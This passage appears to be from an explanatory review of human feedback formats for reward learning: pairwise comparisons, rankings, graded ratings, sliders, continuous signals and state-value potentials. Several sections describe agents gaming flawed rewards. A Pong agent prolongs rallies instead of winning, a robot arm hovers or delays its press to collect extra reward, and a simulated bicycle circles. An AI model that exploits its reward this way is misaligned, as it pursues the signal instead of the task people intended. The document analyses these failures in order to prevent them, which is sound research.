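People had to keep providing comparisons as the agent changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

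The researchers also tested whether scores would have worked as well as comparisons. A program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and they fitted the reward model to these totals by minimising the squared error. They compared this model with one fitted to comparisons that a program had made from the same true rewards.

Comparisons worked much better on the control tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes the totals hard to predict. For the Atari games, they had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect only had to predict the sign of each reward. The two methods often gave very different results on these games, but neither was consistently better.

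The result for control tasks seems odd at first, because anyone who knows two exact totals knows which is larger and by how much. The weakness must therefore lie in how the model learned from the totals, and rescaling them might have helped. The result supports training neural networks on comparisons, but it is not evidence that people compare more reliably than they score, because no person gave a score in this test.

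### A 2021 study of "ranked" and "binary" tasks

Whether longer rankings beat pairs is a separate question. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, doesn't compare the two, although Kaufmann and colleagues report that it does and that rankings do better.

Askell and colleagues used "binary" and "ranked" to describe kinds of task, not forms of feedback. In a binary task, an answer is either right or wrong, as when code passes or fails its tests. In a ranked task, answers vary in quality, as summaries of an article do. For each kind, they trained some language models to imitate good examples and others to score the better of two examples higher. The models trained on pairs did much better than those trained to imitate on ranked tasks, but hardly better on binary ones.

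They trained on pairs in both cases, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Even for a multiple-choice dataset, they paired the right answer with one wrong answer chosen at random. They said training on all the options might work better, but didn't try it. The study therefore doesn't show whether rankings beat pairs. It does support the advocates' more basic claim that, where quality comes in degrees, a model benefits from seeing the worse example alongside the better one.

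Another of its results favours good-or-bad labels. Askell and colleagues trained their models on millions of pairs from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange before training them on a small set of preferences. The earlier training helped more when they first converted each pair into one item marked good and one marked bad. The gain in accuracy was about 5 percentage points when the later training used 500 pairs and 2 points when it used 5,000. They suspected that a model trained on Reddit's rankings has to unlearn them for the next task. These results come from 2021 models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

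### Building a ranking out of pairs

A program can build a ranking without showing the teacher a long list. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds one from answers of "better", "worse" or "equal". The teacher first compares each new segment with one from the middle of the existing list. If the new segment is better, the teacher next compares it with one from the middle of the upper half, and so on until the program can place it.

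Sorting 100 segments this way takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairs. The same number of answers about unrelated pairs would yield only 573 pairs but could cover 1,146 segments. A ranked list therefore yields more pairs per answer but covers less of the agent's behaviour. Choi and colleagues limit this loss of coverage by building several shorter lists instead of one long one. They report large gains over earlier methods on most of their simulated tasks, though they also changed the formula that links scores to choices.

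The method assumes that a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One bad mistake can therefore make many of the derived pairs wrong. If a new segment belongs above 90 of the 100 but the teacher wrongly calls it worse than the middle one, it can rise no higher than the midpoint, and about 40 of the derived pairs are wrong. Mistakes between near-equals do much less harm, because the segment still lands close to its right place. Choi and colleagues concede that real preferences may not be consistent in this way, but they report that the method still worked with noisy answers and with human teachers.

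### Comparing groups of recordings

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the teacher compare many recordings at once. Its program sorts the recordings into clusters of similar behaviour and displays the clusters on a circular chart. The teacher picks two groups, removes any recording that doesn't belong, and says which group is better. The program then draws as many pairs from the two groups as there are recordings in the larger one.

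Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used both this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison to teach Hopper to move to the right. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each method. With groups they produced 86.7% more preferences on average, and 10.8% of these were wrong according to the true reward, against 12.8% with pairs. The groupwise tool gave the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, and its average reward was 1,043, against 648 with pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues say ten people are too few to claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant.

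The figure of 86.7% counts pairs that the program derived from people's judgements, so a teacher's single judgement that one group of five is better than another counts as five preferences. Deriving more pairs did not always help either. When the researchers used every possible pair between two groups, the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Their simulations help separate the effect of grouping from that of choosing what to compare. With the same number of simulated preferences in each condition, groups selected by the program did worse than ordinary pairs, a statistically significant difference. Groups chosen to cover the range from bad to good behaviour did better than pairs, though not significantly, but the simulated teacher chose them using the true returns, which a person can't see. So grouping seems to help by producing more preferences, and perhaps by letting the teacher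 find informative contrasts, but grouping itself doesn't make each preference more useful.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

The most recent test of longer rankings, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), replaced human teachers with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The model judged pictures of a simulated robot arm on three tasks. In each training round it answered four questions, in each of which it compared two pictures or ranked three, four or five. The researchers fitted the rankings either with the Plackett-Luce formula or by splitting them into pairs. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

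| Feedback | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

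Four rankings of five pictures contain 40 pairs, ten times as many as four simple comparisons, but they didn't consistently improve results. Success rates varied widely between runs. With simple pairs, the five rates for closing the door were 0, 0, 75, 20 and 100%. At equal ranking length, Plackett-Luce had no significant advantage over splitting on any task. Its best result, 26% against 7% on the button task with rankings of five, wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

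Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that, given enough data, the Plackett-Luce formula uses rankings more efficiently than splitting them into pairs does. But they also cite experiments by Lee, Yi and Oh in which a form of splitting did better. Choi and colleagues also got better results from pairs in most cases.

Which pictures are ranked may matter more than how many. In a test on the drawer, the model ranked three pictures once per round. The arm succeeded 27% of the time when the pictures were chosen at random and 93% of the time when they showed different stages of the task, though there were only three runs of each.

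The study can show how well an agent learns from rankings of a given quality, but not whether people would produce rankings that good. GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't get bored, and its instructions required a complete order even where the differences were subtle. Katkuri and colleagues think that people may struggle to do this, and that this partly explains why pairwise comparisons are so popular. A longer ranking would also need to teach the agent more per minute of the teacher's time, which the study doesn't address.

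### Near-ties, long lists and the better of two failures

Comparing two attempts is easy when one is plainly better and harder when they are almost equal. Near-equal pairs probably become more common as the agent improves. If the teacher has to choose between them, her answer is close to random, but the program still pushes the two scores apart.

Most researchers therefore don't force her to choose. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equal" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and dropped any pair that she couldn't compare. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), users could skip pairs they couldn't tell apart. Skipping prevents false precision but discards the information that the two were close. "Equal" can hide a preference when a program sorts a long list. A teacher may see no difference between presses at 2.0 and 2.3 seconds, or between 2.3 and 2.6, and still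 prefer 2.0 to 2.6. Choi and colleagues' method would put all three in the same place.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Kaufmann and colleagues agree that rankings carry more information than pairs but are harder to give. The experts who compared groups rated the groupwise tool more efficient and useful than the pairwise tool, but found the pairwise tool easier to use. The expert whose agent scored highest described the pairwise tool as quick and less mentally demanding. None of these studies measured how a person's accuracy changes as a list grows from two items to five or ten, so there is no good evidence for an ideal length.

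A ranking shows which attempt is better but not whether any of them is good, so when two attempts both fail, one still ranks higher. Comparisons with better attempts usually correct this. If the arm knocks the box off the table in two clips, the teacher prefers the gentler knock to the violent one, but prefers a press to either. This only works if the robot has made some better attempts, and Kompatscher and colleagues describe one that at first does little but fall over. A teacher who only ever prefers standing to lying down will get a robot that stands still, so she also has to reward smaller steps, such as crawling forward instead of lying there.

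The missing zero point can mislead the agent even when every comparison is correct. Suppose the reward model learns the robot arm's true rule with 2 extra points per second. When the teacher compares two equally long clips, both totals rise by the same amount, so her answers fit the altered rule as well as the true one. But the arm's attempts end when it presses the button, so slower attempts collect more of the extra points. The two-second press earns 14 points instead of 10, and the clumsy nine-second press earns 21 instead of 3. An agent trained on this rule would learn to delay pressing the button. The experimenter can prevent this by making every attempt last equally long, or by having the teacher compare whole attempts, because her preference for the faster press would rule out the altered version.

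## The case for graded scales

A graded scale lets the teacher say how good an attempt is, so unlike a ranking, it can show that two attempts both failed. She judges one attempt at a time, so she doesn't have to remember another. She has probably also used scales for years to grade homework or review restaurants.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that comparisons also yield little information per answer. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. An answer on a five-level scale carries up to 2.3 bits, if the teacher uses all the levels equally often and applies them consistently. She can rate two nearly equal attempts "good" without having to find a difference between them. She can also give a high score to a segment where the agent happens to do something rare and useful, which encourages it to explore.

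Researchers use the word "scale" for three different tasks. The teacher may rate one recorded segment, move a slider between two segments to show which she prefers and by how much, or give a continuous signal with a mouse while the agent acts. A slider lets her compare two segments, so good results with it don't show that people can rate single segments well. Like a ranking, it also can't show that both segments are bad. A continuous signal needs no recordings but has the reaction delay that TAMER had to correct for.

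### From a rating to a reward

Teachers rate segments with words such as "bad" or "good", but a reward model produces numbers. Nobody knows in advance how high a segment's return must be for a particular teacher to call it good. White and colleagues' program works out this threshold from how often the teacher uses each word.

It first puts the predicted returns on a common range. If R̂ is the return that the reward model predicts for a segment, the normalised return is

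$$\tilde R = \frac{\hat R - \hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from all the segments she has rated so far. The worst prediction becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

Next, the program divides this range into classes, one for each level of the scale. Suppose the teacher has rated ten segments and called five "bad", three "okay" and two "good". The program sorts the ten by predicted return and sets the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the teacher gave that rating. If the normalised returns are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the boundary between "bad" and "okay" is 0.4, halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, and the boundary between "okay" and "good" is 0.8. A more lenient teacher who called only two of the ten "bad" would lower the first boundary to 0.075.

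At this point only the numbers match. The five segments with the lowest predictions may not be the five that she called bad, and training has to bring the two into line. For this the program needs the probability that she would put a segment in class *i*, which lies between the boundaries B_i and B_{i+1}:

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

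The product of the two brackets is negative inside a class and positive outside it, so the class that contains the segment's predicted return gets the highest probability. The constant *k* reflects the teacher's assumed consistency. With *k* = 30, a segment with a predicted return of 0.5 has a probability of 0.08 of being "bad", 0.91 of being "okay" and less than 0.01 of being "good". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the teacher chose. It is 0.09 if she said "okay" and 2.5 if she said "bad". In the second case, training lowers the segment's predicted return.

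Normalisation discards part of what advocates value in a score. Adding the same amount to every return doesn't change the normalised returns. Perfect ratings of equally long segments can therefore fail to correct the faulty rule that gives the robot arm extra points for every second, just as perfect comparisons could. And if the teacher rates every segment "bad", that class covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the rating doesn't affect this program until she rates something else higher.

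### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues first used a simulated teacher, which rated or compared segments according to their true returns. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, 1,000 ratings in five or six classes trained better agents than 1,000 comparisons, and more classes helped. On the four-legged Quadruped, with 2,000 ratings or comparisons, ratings in two or three classes beat comparisons, but more classes made the agents worse. White and colleagues suspect that the class boundaries caused this, because they had simply divided the range of possible returns into equal parts.

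White and colleagues also tested how many levels work best with a human teacher. One of the researchers rated segments of movement by Cheetah, a simulated running robot, on scales with two to eight levels. The agents did better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. The researchers think a person can attach a clear meaning to each level of a short scale but loses track of the meanings on a long one. The evidence for an upper limit is thin because the test used one expert teacher and three runs per scale.

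Their study of 20 newcomers gave participants only two rating classes, so it tested good-or-bad labels against comparisons and did not test a graded scale. Each participant taught one of three simulated robots, using each format for 30 minutes, in random order. The two formats did about equally well on Cheetah, and ratings did slightly better on Swimmer. Hopper learned a backflip with both formats, and the researchers thought that the best one learned from ratings looked better.

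One participant's ratings trained the Cheetah robot very poorly, and White and colleagues suggest that this person may not have understood the task. They therefore also report the average for the three most successful participants, in which ratings do better on both robots. But leaving out the failures removes the cases that would show whether a format is easy to misuse.

Participants gave about 14 ratings or 9 comparisons a minute, which comes to about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons in half an hour. But each comparison involves two clips, so people got through more clips by comparing (about 520) than by rating (420). Comparisons were slower still on Cheetah, where each took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked alike.

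In questionnaires, participants said they found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt more successful when rating. But they liked the two formats equally, and one preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. These answers support advocates' claim that judging a single clip is easy, but participants were rating clips only as "good" or "bad", and choosing between a 6 and a 7 may be harder.

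### R4: training on the order of the ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that White and colleagues' loss pulls all segments in a class towards the middle of that class, even if one "good" press is much faster than another. Their own method, R4, sets no boundaries and uses only the order of the classes.

The program draws one attempt from each class, predicts its return and ranks the attempts by these predictions. It then compares each attempt's rank with its class. If there are *n* classes, numbered from 0 at the bottom, and attempt *i* has class c_i and predicted rank ρ_i, the loss is the mean squared error

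$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\rho_i - c_i)^2$$

Suppose the teacher rates the robot arm's attempts D, C and A as bad (0), okay (1) and good (2), and the reward model predicts returns of 4, 1 and 6 for them. These predictions give D rank 1, C rank 0 and A rank 2. The errors are 1, −1 and 0, so the loss is 2/3. Training lowers the loss by moving D's predicted return below C's, and the size of the gap makes no difference.

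Ordinary ranks are hard to train on because a small change to a prediction usually leaves them unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the reward model. R4 instead uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the predictions. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and Kharyal and colleagues give soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

If the ratings contain no errors and the ranks are exact, R4's loss is provably lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every attempt a higher return than any attempt from a lower class. The teacher's true reward function is one of these, provided the reward model can represent it. White and colleagues' loss may not be lowest for the true reward function, because the returns it gives may not fall in the middle of each class.

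In simulated tests on three tasks with stored recordings, R4 either trained an agent faster than the older rating method or produced a better one. Kharyal and colleagues then let the agent learn while a program answered questions about its behaviour. They compared R4 with the older rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) on six tasks where simulated robots stand, walk or run. Averaged over training, R4 did best on all six. The largest gap was on the task where a humanoid learns to stand. R4's final return there was 537, and no other method got above about 30.

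Kharyal and colleagues' summary of their results is stronger than their statistics support. They say that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals on three tasks, but at their chosen significance threshold of 0.0125, their figures support this only for the humanoid. They also report significantly higher final returns on four tasks, but some of their p-values look too small for five runs per method. On a walking task, R4 averaged 737 and QPA 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. They give p = 0.005, but five independent runs of each method with those figures would give about 0.4. They may have counted several measurements from one run as separate results. On the two Quadruped tasks, R4 had no clear advantage over the older rating method.

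The simulated teacher was also unusually good at rating. On Cheetah and Quadruped it began with 17 levels, nine of them for returns below 100 out of a possible 1,000, so it could distinguish between very poor attempts early in training, when all of them were very poor. After the first 40 answers it merged these nine levels into three. The teacher could make such fine distinctions because it knew the true returns, whereas a person would have to make them by eye.

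Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of answers from a simulated teacher, so comparisons covered twice as many segments as ratings did. This budget probably favours comparisons in terms of human time, since White and colleagues' participants took longer to make each comparison than each rating.

R4 seems to tolerate errors in the ratings. On a balancing task, the researchers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. With 80% of the ratings moved, R4 did about as well as the older method with 10% moved.

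They also asked eight people to rate stored recordings of Hopper, Reacher (a simulated arm that has to touch a target) or both. Participants chose their own scales and used 4 to 12 levels. They could skip a clip, or add a lower score if they saw one worse than any before it. The researchers trained on 100 ratings from each person per task. R4 reached an average return of −28 on Reacher, against −45 for the older rating method, and 1,410 on Hopper, against 724. On Reacher it did almost as well with people's ratings as with simulated ones.

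This study is the better evidence for long scales, since it shows that an agent can learn from people who use more than seven levels. Participants reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But none of them gave comparisons, so the study can't show that ratings are the better format or that they take less work. The researchers had also told participants how to order typical behaviour, so they didn't have to invent a standard. For Hopper, falling at once was worst and several hops in a row were best.

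### A slider between two attempts

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked users to compare two attempts by setting a slider instead of choosing one. The slider runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no preference and each end means a strong preference for one of the attempts.

Their model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until the teacher reaches an end:

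$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}, \quad \text{limited to the range from } -1 \text{ to } 1$$

Here δ is the largest difference between any two attempts, and the teacher moves the slider all the way once a difference reaches α times δ. In the robot-arm table, δ is 12, the difference in return between A and D. For the difference of 5 between B and C, a teacher with α = 1 moves the slider to 0.42, while a more emphatic teacher, with α = 0.5, moves it to 0.83. The more emphatic teacher moves it all the way for the difference of 7 between A and C. The program estimates both α and the teacher's preferences from her answers.

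A choice between two attempts shows only that one is worth at least as much as the other. A slider position short of the end also shows how much more that attempt is worth, relative to δ, so it rules out more possible reward functions. In a driving simulation, the slider worked better than a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal", whichever way the program picked its questions.

Wilde and colleagues then had 18 people, and later another 14, teach a robot to serve a drink. The participants cared about things like the type of drink, the robot's speed and whether its arm passed over a pan on the stove. After ten questions, the program predicted a participant's further answers much better when it had learned from the slider than from choices. Those further answers also came from a slider, which might have favoured the slider, but it still did better in a check that mixed slider answers and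 choices.

The better predictions didn't lead to behaviour that people clearly preferred. When the program picked questions at random, participants rated the resulting behaviour 3.6 out of 5 after slider answers and 3.9 after choices. When it picked informative questions, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy, because ten answers of either kind were enough to find a good way to serve a drink.

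Participants rated choices easier than the slider, at 4.5 out of 5 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second. They didn't find the slider more expressive, although expressiveness was the reason for using it. Their slider answers were also imprecise. The slider had 21 positions, 0.1 apart, but the program predicted answers best with the typical error set to 0.35, more than three positions. A slider with fewer positions might have done as well.

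### A continuous signal while the agent acts

Deep TAMER's teachers pressed a key only occasionally. In GUIDE (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the teacher moves a mouse over a window while she watches the agent, and the program reads a value at every step. It adds this value to any reward from the environment and trains the agent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict her signals so that it can replace her when she stops.

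Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 people with no experience of the tasks, far more than most studies of live teaching. Each taught for ten minutes, and then the second network took over for another ten. The tasks were a version of Bowling and two maze games, one about finding treasure and one about catching an opponent. The researchers compared GUIDE with a version of Deep TAMER they had adapted to these tasks, in which teachers gave separate good or bad signals. GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher in the maze games, and the two methods performed about equally in Bowling.

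It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the continuous scale, because GUIDE also uses the game's own reward and plans ahead, whereas Deep TAMER only maximises the teacher's predicted feedback at the next step. Among the 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE led Deep TAMER by up to 50 points, but it led the same learning algorithm without a teacher by at most 30. Some of its lead over Deep TAMER therefore probably comes from the game's reward. A fairer test would keep GUIDE's algorithm and replace the mouse with two buttons.

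The continuous signal makes it simpler to match feedback to the actions it refers to. Zhang and colleagues shifted all the signals back by a fixed delay, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes, instead of spreading each key press over several earlier actions. They chose these delays by testing themselves and used them for everyone, though people's reaction times differ. A mouse at rest in the window also keeps sending the same value, so the agent can't distinguish steady approval from a teacher who has stopped paying attention.

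### Scores from 1 to 7 for ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a graded scale in its current work on ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and judge possible replies. A reviewer summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises a set of replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, which draws on Cox's report, adds that each prompt has four replies. The reviewer scores each one from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and gives written reasons.

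This procedure lets the reviewer compare the four replies, as in a ranking, and still say that all of them are poor. Scores of 6, 6, 4 and 2 rank five of the six pairs. Scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1 rank the same five but also show that even the best replies need work. In the written reasons, the reviewer can also note that a reply is "kind, but wrong", which a ChatGPT user couldn't do with two buttons.

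OpenAI's choice shows that a large company finds such scores worth paying for, but not that they train a better chatbot than comparisons would. Professional review also doesn't guarantee a fixed standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, one reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The same reply might therefore earn a 6 under one version and a 4 under the next.

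### Uneven steps, personal scales and a moving standard

Critics of scores usually object that the steps between them are uneven, as they were in the robot-arm table. An algorithm that treated scores as amounts of return would therefore learn the wrong differences in return. Advocates can reply that neither rating method treats scores this way. White and colleagues' classes can have different widths, and R4 ignores the widths.

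But a program that uses only the order of the ratings loses most of what they could show about how good an attempt is. It treats them as a ranking with many ties. The remaining argument for ratings is that they require fewer answers from the teacher, and it is a strong one. If a teacher sorts 100 segments into five classes of 20, her 100 answers determine the order of 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Choi and colleagues' method of building a ranked list orders every pair but may need 573 comparisons.

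Those 4,000 pairs are correct only if the teacher applies the same standard throughout, and pairing scores from two teachers is even riskier. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, and they warn against comparing raw scores from different people. A company with hundreds of reviewers and one chatbot can't train a separate model for each reviewer. It could compare only the scores that one reviewer gave to replies to the same prompt, but then it would be using the ratings as comparisons.

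Scores also crowd together. A teacher who gives a 10 early on has no higher score left for a better attempt. Kharyal and colleagues' participants could extend their scales, and Wilde and colleagues' program can learn that a teacher readily uses the end of the slider. Neither remedy recovers a difference between two attempts that both got the top mark. White and colleagues expect crowding to get worse during training, because more segments fall into the same class. Some of Kharyal and colleagues' participants had the opposite problem and put only one attempt in a class. R4 draws one attempt from every class each time, so it uses that attempt in every draw, and one careless score can do a lot of damage.

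Drift is harder to deal with. Suppose a teacher gives the robot arm an 8 for a nine-second press in the first hour, when most attempts fail, and a 6 for a four-second press in the third hour, when she has come to expect better. Ordering the presses by score would put the slower one first. Kharyal and colleagues show that R4 can still find the right order when individual ratings are wrong, as long as better attempts get higher ratings on average. A rising standard can break that condition by lowering the scores of later, better attempts as a group. Their participants rated a fixed set of recordings in about an hour, so the study hardly tested this.

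A direct comparison between the old press and the new one would expose the mistake at once. White and colleagues propose combining ratings with comparisons for a related reason, since their method doesn't distinguish between segments in the same class. They would use ratings first, to learn quickly what is broadly good and bad, and then comparisons to refine the result.

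## The case for judging how promising a state is

A chess player can glance at a position and say that White is winning without knowing which moves led there. Advocates of state-value judgements want agents to learn from judgements like this. Such a judgement reflects what is likely to follow, so the agent doesn't have to discover distant consequences by trial and error.

The simplest value-learning algorithms revise their estimate of a state's value after each step, using the reward and the current estimate for the next state. Suppose the robot arm is rewarded only when the button goes down, and it takes the same route every time. The first success changes the estimate for the last state before the press, and each later success extends the change back by one state. If the press is nine steps away, the estimate for the starting state doesn't change until the ninth success. A teacher who calls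 an early state "very promising" supplies that information immediately. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that an expert's values might be reusable in other tasks with similar states and actions, which would reduce the feedback needed.

Judgements of state value have had the fewest direct tests of the four formats, so much of the case for them rests on mathematics. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found too few studies to compare the use of human value functions with other methods. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, lists ways to use a person's signal as a value and says it isn't clear which is best.

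### Three ways to use the teacher's number

To simplify the arithmetic, the arm now receives a reward of 1 for pressing the button, which ends the attempt, and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The teacher rates states from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (practically done). She gives 0.5 when the gripper is near the box and 0.7 when it is right beside the button.

One way to use her ratings is as a starting point. The agent keeps an estimate Q for each action in each state, and the program sets these estimates to her rating of the state before learning begins. Another is to start the agent's estimates at zero and add her rating whenever the agent uses one. The third way, potential-based reward shaping, leaves the estimates alone and adds an extra reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

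$$F = \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Moving from near the box to beside the button earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.25. Researchers call V a *potential* when it is used this way.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) that the first and third ways have the same effect. For example, suppose two agents have a learning rate of 0.5. One starts at her ratings, and the other starts at zero but receives F. Both move from near the box to beside the button. The first agent compares its old estimate of 0.5 with 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and raises it by half the difference, to 0.565. The second receives 0.13 and raises its estimate from 0 to 0.065. The estimates still differ by 0.5, her rating of the state. This difference is the same for every action there, so both agents prefer the same action. Adding her rating whenever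 the agent uses an estimate, including during updates, also gives the same result. But adding it only when the agent chooses an action doesn't change the choice, because every action in the state gets the same bonus.

The equivalence holds for agents that learn from the same experience and choose actions by the differences between their value estimates, provided the potential is fixed. If the teacher keeps revising her ratings, shaping no longer matches any set of starting values, although *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best policy stays the same.

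Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine a trained TAMER model with the task's own reward in Mountain Car, including versions of all three. Several did better than TAMER alone or ordinary learning alone. But the teachers had judged actions, so the researchers set a state's potential to the highest approval that the model predicted for any action in that state. This is a poor measure of how promising the state is, because a teacher may approve just as strongly of catching a falling box as of pressing the button.

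### Why the arm hovers beside the button

The arm learns to stall if its reward at every step is the teacher's rating itself, even though this scheme seems simpler. Hovering beside the button forever gives it a total reward of 0.7 + 0.63 + 0.567 + … = 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, while pressing the button gives it 1 and ends the attempt.

| What the arm receives | Hovers for ever | Presses at once |
|---|---|---|
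| Task reward only | 0 | 1 |
| Task reward plus the rating of each state | 7 | 1 |
| Task reward plus F | −0.7 | 0.3 |

With F, each step of hovering earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.07, or −0.7 in total. Pressing earns 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3. The gap is 1, the same as under the task reward alone.

This is no accident of the numbers. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀ to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

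$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has value 0, only −V(s₀) remains, and nothing the arm does can change that. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form keeps the best policy, and traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of other forms. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls one in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect reward. A potential would have taken back on the return half of the circle whatever it paid on the way out.

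The program has to set the value of a final state to 0 itself, because no reward is left to collect there. Most people would rate the state where the button is pressed as the best of all. If the program keeps that high rating, the first term in the sum remains, and the arm can earn extra reward by ending its attempts in states the rater likes.

Because of the same cancellation, every policy earns −V(s₀) when there is no task reward, so a potential can speed up learning but can't determine what the agent should learn. Labels, comparisons and scores can all replace a missing reward function, whereas state-value judgements used as a potential require an existing one. An agent could instead look one step ahead and move to whichever state the teacher rates highest, but it would need to know where each action leads, and nothing would correct the teacher's mistakes.

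Very good judgements of state value help a great deal when a reward function exists. Under the original rule, the arm loses 1 point a second and gains 12 for a press, with no discount. For a competent arm, the starting state is worth 10 and the state above the button is worth 11. With these values as potentials, moving over the button scores −1 + 11 − 10 = 0, pushing down scores 11 + 0 − 11 = 0, and swinging sideways scores −1 + 0 − 11 = −12. Every right move scores 0 and every mistake scores less, so the agent can find the best policy by looking at a single step. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) identifies this kind of shaping as theoretically optimal for working out which action deserves credit, but the result assumes the exact values, which no teacher has.

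### FRESH: good and bad states in two video games

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct test with people. A teacher watched recordings of an agent playing the Atari games Bowling and Skiing, slowed down if necessary, and could label actions and states separately as good or bad. She was asked to judge an action on its own merits, even if the agent was in a poor position, and a state by the rewards the agent could still get from it. She could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

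The researchers chose these games because many leading learning algorithms could not play them as well as people do. One difficulty is that the score arrives late. In Skiing, the agent only learns at the end how many gates it passed. The researchers collected 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing from random play, and asked for more during training. A set of neural networks learned to predict the labels, and the program ignored predictions that varied too much between networks. It then added 0.2 to the game's reward when the agent took the action predicted to be best, and 0.1 when it reached a state predicted to be good.

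Over five runs, the agents averaged 187 in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. A standard learner without feedback averaged 70.5 in Bowling. But Deep TAMER had already reached about 180 in Bowling without using state labels or the game's score.

Xiao and colleagues also reused the Bowling labels to test each kind of label separately. Agents trained with action labels alone did almost as well as agents trained with both kinds, while those trained with state labels alone never scored well.

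FRESH rewards the agent for being in a good state, which is the mistake that makes the robot arm hover, so the test shows only that state labels make a poor plain reward in one game. Early in training, the agents could get stuck revisiting the same states, so FRESH added a penalty whenever the picture barely changed. The paper notes that potentials would solve the problem but leaves them for future work. The same labels might have done better as a potential, though a two-level potential would not measure progress from one good state to another.

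### Learning a potential from ranked states

A teacher may find it hard to say whether a state deserves 0.5 or 0.6, but easy to say which of two states is closer to the goal. In *Potential based reward shaping using learning to rank* (2017), the user ranks some of a robot's states, a learning algorithm extends these partial rankings to all of them, and a mapping function turns each state's rank into a value. The resulting agent clearly beat one without feedback in a simulated task. The thesis *Computational reinforcement learning using rewards from human feedback* describes a similar method, in which people order states by their distance from the goal. An agent trained this way needed only a few answers and learned much faster than one without feedback. Neither comparison shows whether the same effort from the teacher would have worked better if spent on labelling actions or ranking whole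 attempts.

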